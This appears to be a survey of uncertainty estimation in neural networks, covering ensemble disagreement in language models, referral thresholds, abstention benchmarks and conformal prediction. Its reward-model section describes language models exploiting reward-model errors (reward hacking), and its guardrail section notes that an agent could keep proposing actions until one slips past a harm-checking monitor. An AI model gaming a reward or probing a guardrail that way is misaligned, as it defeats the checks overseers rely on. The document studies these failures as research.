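The left-hand side is the error that better knowledge could remove. The visible part is the improvement from combining the models, and the invisible part is the error they share. The researchers combined predictions mainly by averaging the models' log-probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. With this rule, the visible part depends only on how the models' predictions differ, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct token.

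Suppose only two tokens are possible and the first is certain to come next, so that $E=0$. One model assigns it a probability of 0.8 and another assigns it 0.2. Their average loss is 0.92 nats. The combined prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 nats, so 0.22 nats are visible and 0.69 are shared. If both models had assigned it 0.4, their average loss would also be 0.92 nats, but none of it would be visible.

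Well-calibrated models can still make the same errors. A model that always predicted each token's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated, like the constant classifier of medical scans, but several copies of it would make identical predictions that took no account of the context.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared groups of public models that differed only in their random seeds, or sometimes in details of their training, along with small character-level models of their own. The public models read text collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with their training data. Both kinds of error fell roughly as a power of the number of weights, but the visible part fell more slowly in every family. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, the exponents were 0.162 for visible error and 0.240 for shared error. A model ten times larger therefore keeps

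$$10^{-0.162}\approx69\%\ \text{of the disagreement and}\quad10^{-0.240}\approx58\%\ \text{of the shared error.}$$

If disagreement made up 20% of the removable error at one model size, it would make up 23% in a model ten times larger and 30% in one a thousand times larger. Ou and colleagues found that larger models produce lower uncertainty estimates. For ensembles, this decline is largely justified, since the error falls even faster than the disagreement. But the disagreement would still understate the error, because the ensemble's members would share most of it.

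After an early phase of training, the amount of disagreement changed little with more data. It also changed little with context beyond a modest amount. In larger models, a larger share of the disagreement came from hard-to-predict tokens. In the larger public models, disagreement was also a better guide than entropy to where a model's error was.

The main weakness of the analysis is that it depends on $E$, which nobody can measure directly. The estimate was 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. This uncertainty affects the exponent for shared error but not the one for disagreement, and under some estimates of $E$ the visible share grows only slightly. The data fit almost equally well if total error, instead of shared error, follows a power law, so extrapolating far beyond the tested sizes is risky.

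The different exponents also affect whether it is better to combine two models or train a single model of twice the size. The benefit of increasing model size shrinks faster than the benefit of combining models, so ensembles should eventually have the lower loss. Most of the ensembles tested still had a higher loss than the larger model, but the gap narrowed with size, and some already had a lower loss on specialised text such as chess games or music notation.

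### What shared training does to disagreement

One can save computation by training a single model part of the way, then continuing from that point several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this late branching on their character-level models. If the copies share the first $b$ units of a training run of length $T$, the fraction of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate runs, is about

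$$0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}.$$

Sharing the first 1% of training reduces disagreement by about 11%, and sharing the first half reduces it by 63%. By extrapolation, sharing 90% would reduce it by 82%.

The copies share the same starting weights and the training before they branch, so only the remaining steps can make them differ. Copies that branched later ended up with more similar weights, which fits Fort and colleagues' finding that networks from one training run stay near one minimum and make similar predictions. Nobody has explained why the loss follows a power law. Penalizing agreement during training, the obvious remedy, increased disagreement but made the individual models worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

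Adapters limit the differences between copies further, because the copies permanently share all their pretrained weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained separate adapters on models that had completed 62.5% of their training. The resulting copies disagreed a quarter to half as much as copies in which all the weights continued to train. By the formula, training all the weights keeps about 30% of the disagreement between separate runs, so adapters keep roughly 8% to 15%. Even adapters with a rank of half the layer's width produced less than half as much disagreement as training all the weights.

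This limits what Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA can detect. They represent uncertainty about what the fine-tuning data do not determine, but treat the pretrained weights as known. Every sample therefore starts with the same mistakes from the pretrained model, and computing the adapter posterior exactly would not change that. This matters less when the uncertainty of interest comes from a small fine-tuning set, as in the active-learning test. Dominik Mühlematter and colleagues also reported good diversity from LoRA ensembles in classification, but compared them with other methods that share a pretrained model, not with separately pretrained models.

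The ten Llama 3 samples differed only in the weights of one layer, yet their disagreement still separated Samoan from English, so limited disagreement can be enough to detect a very unfamiliar input. A falsehood learned in pretraining is harder to detect, because the samples may all produce it with high confidence.

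## Whether the uncertainty helps where safety is at stake

An uncertainty estimate makes a system safer only if it is high when the system is likely to be wrong, and if someone or something acts on it. The system might abstain, ask a person or choose a more cautious action, and each of these needs a rule for how much uncertainty should trigger it.

### When to refer a case

Suppose a network estimates the probability $p$ that a scan shows a disease. Missing the disease costs 1,000, a false alarm costs 50, and a review by a doctor, who we assume is always right, costs 20. The expected costs are

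$$\text{report healthy: }1000\,p,\qquad \text{report diseased: }50\,(1-p),\qquad \text{refer: }20 .$$

Reporting the scan as healthy gives the lowest expected loss when $p$, the probability of disease, is below 2%, as does reporting it as diseased when $p$ is above 60%. Scans between these thresholds should go to the doctor. If the loss from missing the disease were only 200, the lower threshold would rise to 10%.

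The rule uses only $p$, the posterior predictive probability, so it doesn't require separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But the value of a review depends on which kind of uncertainty is present. If the scan is too blurred for the doctor to do better than the network, referral costs 20 without improving the diagnosis.

The thresholds also assume that $p$ is calibrated. Suppose that at a new hospital, the network assigns a probability of 1% to 1,000 scans, but 5% of them show the disease. Reporting all 1,000 as healthy then costs 50,000, while reviewing them would have cost 20,000. A hospital can avoid relying on the exact value of $p$ by referring a fixed share of scans, as in the diabetic retinopathy study. This only requires the network to rank the scans correctly, but the share referred doesn't rise even when there are many more scans that the network can't classify reliably.

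### Abstaining and spotting unfamiliar images

Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods on these tasks in 2026, and the table gives some of their ImageNet results. The first column is accuracy on the images where a method does not abstain, averaged over all rates of abstention. The others give the AUROC for detecting images outside the training classes, first for images similar to those in ImageNet and then for quite different ones. The credal wrapper keeps the range of an ensemble's probabilities for each class instead of their average.

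| Method | Accuracy with abstention | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

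The ensemble made about a ninth fewer errors than the single network on the images it kept, a real but small gain for several times the computation. On unfamiliar images similar to the training data, even the credal wrapper ranked one pair in five wrongly. Temperature scaling achieved more than half of the ensemble's improvement on images quite unlike the training data, though it made abstention worse. On CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop did worse than the single network on all three measures.

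These test images were not chosen to fool the network. Uncertainty faces a harder test when another system searches for its mistakes.

### Reward models under pressure

Developers commonly train language models to give responses that people prefer. They ask people which of two responses is better, over many pairs, and train a reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model gives two responses scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Because the reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons, it overrates some responses, and the language model learns to produce them. Past some point, the responses get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

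In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two lower the score of a response on which the models disagree. The researchers used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people.

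They first had the language model write up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but the mean did not when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

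Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, and a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. Suppose four reward models give a response a score of 3 and a fifth gives it −2, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. With $\beta=2$, the exact formula gives 0.65 and the variance rule gives 1. With $\beta=0.25$, the exact formula gives −1.6, but the variance rule gives −6, far below the score from any of the five models. The variance itself is also uncertain, with a typical error of about 71% when there are only five models.

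If all five models give a bad response a score of 3, the variance is zero and every rule for combining the scores returns 3. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this happens often. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on human preference data by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained models five times. On a summarisation task, they picked the highest-reward summary from many candidates and measured how often a larger reward model scored it above an ordinary summary. It did so 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble with separate pretraining. The smaller gain with shared pretraining fits the loss of disagreement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues later measured in models with shared training.

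But even separately pretrained models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The ensembles did not prevent any of this, because all their members rewarded it. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are less encouraging than Coste and colleagues', but they are probably a better guide to practice because they are based on preference labels from people, not from another reward model.

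### How many independent judges?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared error limits an ensemble. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation $\rho$, their mean is only as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8.

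The judges' scores can't reveal the shared part, so measuring it takes outside evidence, such as a checked solution.

Searching through more candidates makes the shared error more harmful. If the averaged error has variance $v$ and light enough tails, the best-scoring of $K$ candidates is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, apart from any constant offset. Suppose each judge's error has variance 1. With 32 candidates, the limit is 1.3 for four independent judges and 2.1 for judges as correlated as those in the test. With 1,000 candidates, the limit for the correlated judges rises to 3.0.

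In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab combined five judges to pick one of 32 answers from a small language model. Averaging the judges' scores picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and overrated the chosen answers much less. A rule that penalised disagreement between judges was not clearly better than the plain mean. The test was hard for every rule because the model had produced a correct answer to only 41% of the problems.

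*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of adapters, MC dropout and a Bayesian last layer. No method was best throughout, and the size and initial training of the underlying language model made more difference than the choice of method. The comparison measured accuracy and calibration on fixed data, so it doesn't show which method would hold up best when a language model is trained against the reward model with reinforcement learning.

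### A Bayesian guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and Malkin (2024) propose a more ambitious use of the posterior in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* A predictor would keep a posterior over theories of how the world works, use it to check each action an AI agent proposes, and reject those too likely to violate a safety specification. Averaging over the theories may hide a danger that only an improbable one predicts, so they derive upper bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory, which is unknown.

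A simple bound of this kind works as follows. Let $w_\tau$ be the posterior probability of theory $\tau$, and let $c$ be a cutoff. If the true theory $\tau^*$ has a posterior probability of at least $c$, then

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau:\,w_\tau\ge c}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau).$$

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and give an action a probability of harm of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.6, respectively. The posterior-weighted average is 0.014, so a guardrail that accepts a probability of harm up to 0.05 would allow the action. If the guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm among theories that pass a cutoff of 0.01, the bound is 0.6 and it rejects the action.

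The required cutoff also follows from probability theory. If the data really come from $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability, however much data arrives. A prior probability of 0.2 and a $\delta$ of 0.05 give the cutoff of 0.01. However, any theory detailed enough to describe the real world would have a tiny prior probability. If it were $10^{-30}$, the same $\delta$ would give a cutoff of $5\times10^{-32}$. This would admit far-fetched theories that predict disaster from almost anything, so the guardrail would be safe but would reject nearly every action.

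The bound therefore requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a non-negligible prior probability. It also requires a definition of harm whose probability can be calculated under every theory. Using the bound means computing the posterior and searching it for the plausible theory under which harm is most likely. Bengio and his co-authors say only that this is possible in principle, with enough computing power. The HMC study used an enormous amount of computation on a single image classifier, and its chains still gave different predictions on corrupted images.

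*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the idea into "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. It could act as a guardrail for an AI agent, or for another copy of itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues more formally that such a predictor would be safe. The predictor would learn to approximate the posterior probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is so", so that it treats people's claims as evidence to explain instead of imitating them. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

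In this design, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm when the system answers and when it abstains. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.4%, the log-odds rise by 1.39, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare among those training could produce, and that nothing in the training favours them. In their main theorem, they prove that under these assumptions training is unlikely to produce one. The theorem does not cover misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also defines safety relative to the posterior, which may itself miss a hazard. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but do not give an algorithm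 for it.

The reward-model results also suggest that an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes can find cases where the guardrail underestimates harm, much as a language model optimised against a reward model can find responses that the reward model overrates. This can happen even if the predictor is honest, because an honest predictor can still make mistakes. Using the highest estimate of harm from any plausible theory would help only where at least one of those theories predicts the harm.

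### Ignorance that the posterior leaves out

In a 2024 position paper, Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argued that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning because the field's focus on accuracy neglects uncertainty, active learning and continual learning. Critics object less to these aims than to the claim that a posterior over weights measures what a system does not know.

One objection is that Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses in the model. Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$, the model contains only straight lines, and the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the line $y=x-\tfrac16$. At $x=2$ it predicts 1.83 with increasing certainty, though the correct value is 4. A more flexible model's uncertainty also excludes any possibility the model leaves out. Defenders can reply that large networks represent far more functions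 than straight lines, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement reveals a larger share of the error in larger language models, although most of the error remained undetected.

Such omissions also distort the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, as the earlier example of the coin with two identical faces shows. If every network in an ensemble gives heads a probability of 0.5, their predictions are identical, so the entropy split classifies all 0.69 nats as aleatoric, even though looking at the coin would remove the uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the aleatoric term includes any ignorance that all the networks share. A system that asks for help only when the epistemic term is high would therefore not ask for help with this coin.

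Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty has had mixed success even in active learning, where the argument for it seems strongest. Hofman and colleagues tested a deep ensemble on a synthetic table with five classes. Its accuracy, averaged over the rounds of labelling, was 0.783 when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty and 0.857 when it used total uncertainty. An ordinary network that chose at random reached 0.875. Depeweg and colleagues had found the opposite on their toy problem, where epistemic uncertainty was the better guide. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. They also say that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle of choosing examples by it.

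Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from predicting errors. A drawing of a cat is unlike any photograph in the training set, but a network may classify it correctly and with justifiably high confidence. A blurred photograph of a familiar kind may be impossible to classify. A high AUROC for unfamiliar images is therefore only indirect evidence that a method's uncertainty predicts its errors. If the main aim is to reject images of the wrong kind, a detector built for that purpose may work better, as the comparison with HMC on house numbers showed. For referral, the more relevant test is whether uncertainty predicts errors on the cases the system will receive.

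### Conformal prediction

A cheaper alternative to a posterior is conformal prediction, which can turn the output of any trained classifier into a set of possible answers. The common version works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score of one minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct class.
3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate.
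4. For a new input, return every class with a probability of at least $1-q$.

With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $q$ is 0.75, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.25. For a scan with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 for three diagnoses, the set contains the first two. A hospital could send any scan whose set contains more than one diagnosis to a doctor.

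The set contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ however bad the model is, though a bad model returns large, unhelpful sets. The proof assumes only that the new example and the $n$ others are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. With $n=99$, for example, it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100.

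The guarantee no longer holds when new cases come from a different distribution, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. It also fails if an agent searches for inputs on which the model errs, because those inputs are not exchangeable with the earlier examples. Recalibration has the same weakness. Temperature scaling, for example, calibrated poorly on badly corrupted images.

Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over all cases. A method could be right for 95% of 900 common cases and 45% of 100 rare ones, and still achieve 90% overall. The 90% is also not guaranteed among the scans that get a single diagnosis, which no doctor would check. Hofman and colleagues compared average and per-image coverage on microscope images of mouse bone that several experts had labelled. The standard method's sets contained the correct label 90% of the time, but they covered at least 90%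 of the experts' labels on only 74% of the images. Another conformal method raised this to 79%, with sets about a quarter larger.

The two approaches can also be combined, because conformal prediction can use probabilities from any model, including a Bayesian network. Better probabilities give smaller prediction sets, and conformal prediction uses held-out examples to provide a guarantee that the approximate posterior lacks. Conformal prediction is the better starting point for controlling the average error rate on familiar kinds of data. A posterior is more useful for choosing what to learn next, or for inputs unlike any labelled examples, though its error bars on such inputs have no comparable guarantee.

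### Evidence from use

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, simulations and tests on stored data. The retinopathy study, for example, did not follow doctors who received the referred cases, so it could not measure whether patients did better.

In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), both at the Canadian bank CIBC, describe an example closer to practice, a system that extracts figures from financial documents. If repeated passes with dropout give very different values for a field such as an interest rate, the system flags it for a person to check. This is sensible because a manual check costs little and a wrong figure may be expensive. The example illustrates how the method would work, but is not evidence of how many errors it catches.

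Pesaranghader and Li also suggest that dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks give uncertainty estimates that are usable without checking their calibration. The tests by Ovadia and colleagues on corrupted images contradict this. A bank that relied on a fixed threshold would need to keep checking a random sample of the unflagged fields, because the system would not flag errors on which all the passes agree.
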